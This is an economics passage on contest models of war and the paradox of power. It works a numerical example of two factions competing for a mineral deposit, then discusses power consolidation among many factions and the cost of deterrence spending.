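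The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* model two countries fighting over something that neither owns yet. With m = 1 and equal skill, each country spends a quarter of the prize's value on the fight, however rich it is. Suppose A, with 40 units, and D, with 15, compete for a mineral deposit worth 40. The table gives their average results for m = 1 and m = 2.

| | A spends | D spends | A's capital afterwards | D's capital afterwards | Ratio |
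|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fight | | | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| m = 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| m = 2 | 19 | 15 | 45.6 | 15.4 | 3.0 |

With m = 1, D commits two thirds of its capital, A commits a quarter, and the gap between them narrows. With m = 2, D would like to spend more than it has, and the gap widens. The size of the prize also matters. If the deposit were worth 200 and m were 1, both factions would commit all their capital and divide the deposit in proportion to it, so the ratio would stay at 2.7. Unclaimed resources in space would be worth far more than any faction's present capital, which suggests that poorer factions could not count on this paradox to narrow the gap there.

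Poorer factions do worse in a model where factions build up power over many years. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, finds two opposing effects. Closely matched rivals keep investing in power to avoid falling behind, but those already far behind lose the incentive to invest. With few factions, the first effect can keep them equal. As their number grows, equality becomes unstable, and with enough of them, only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies are stable. This fits Millidge's prediction of a few unequal powers reasonably well, though it also allows for a single ruler.

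The paradox of power can reverse if the factions arm but never fight. Suppose A and D each spend one unit a year on arms to deter the other. This lowers A's growth rate by 2.5 percentage points and D's by 6.7, so D loses share every year the peace lasts. If B, C and D share the cost of matching A's one unit, each gives up only 1.7 points of growth, compared with A's 2.5.
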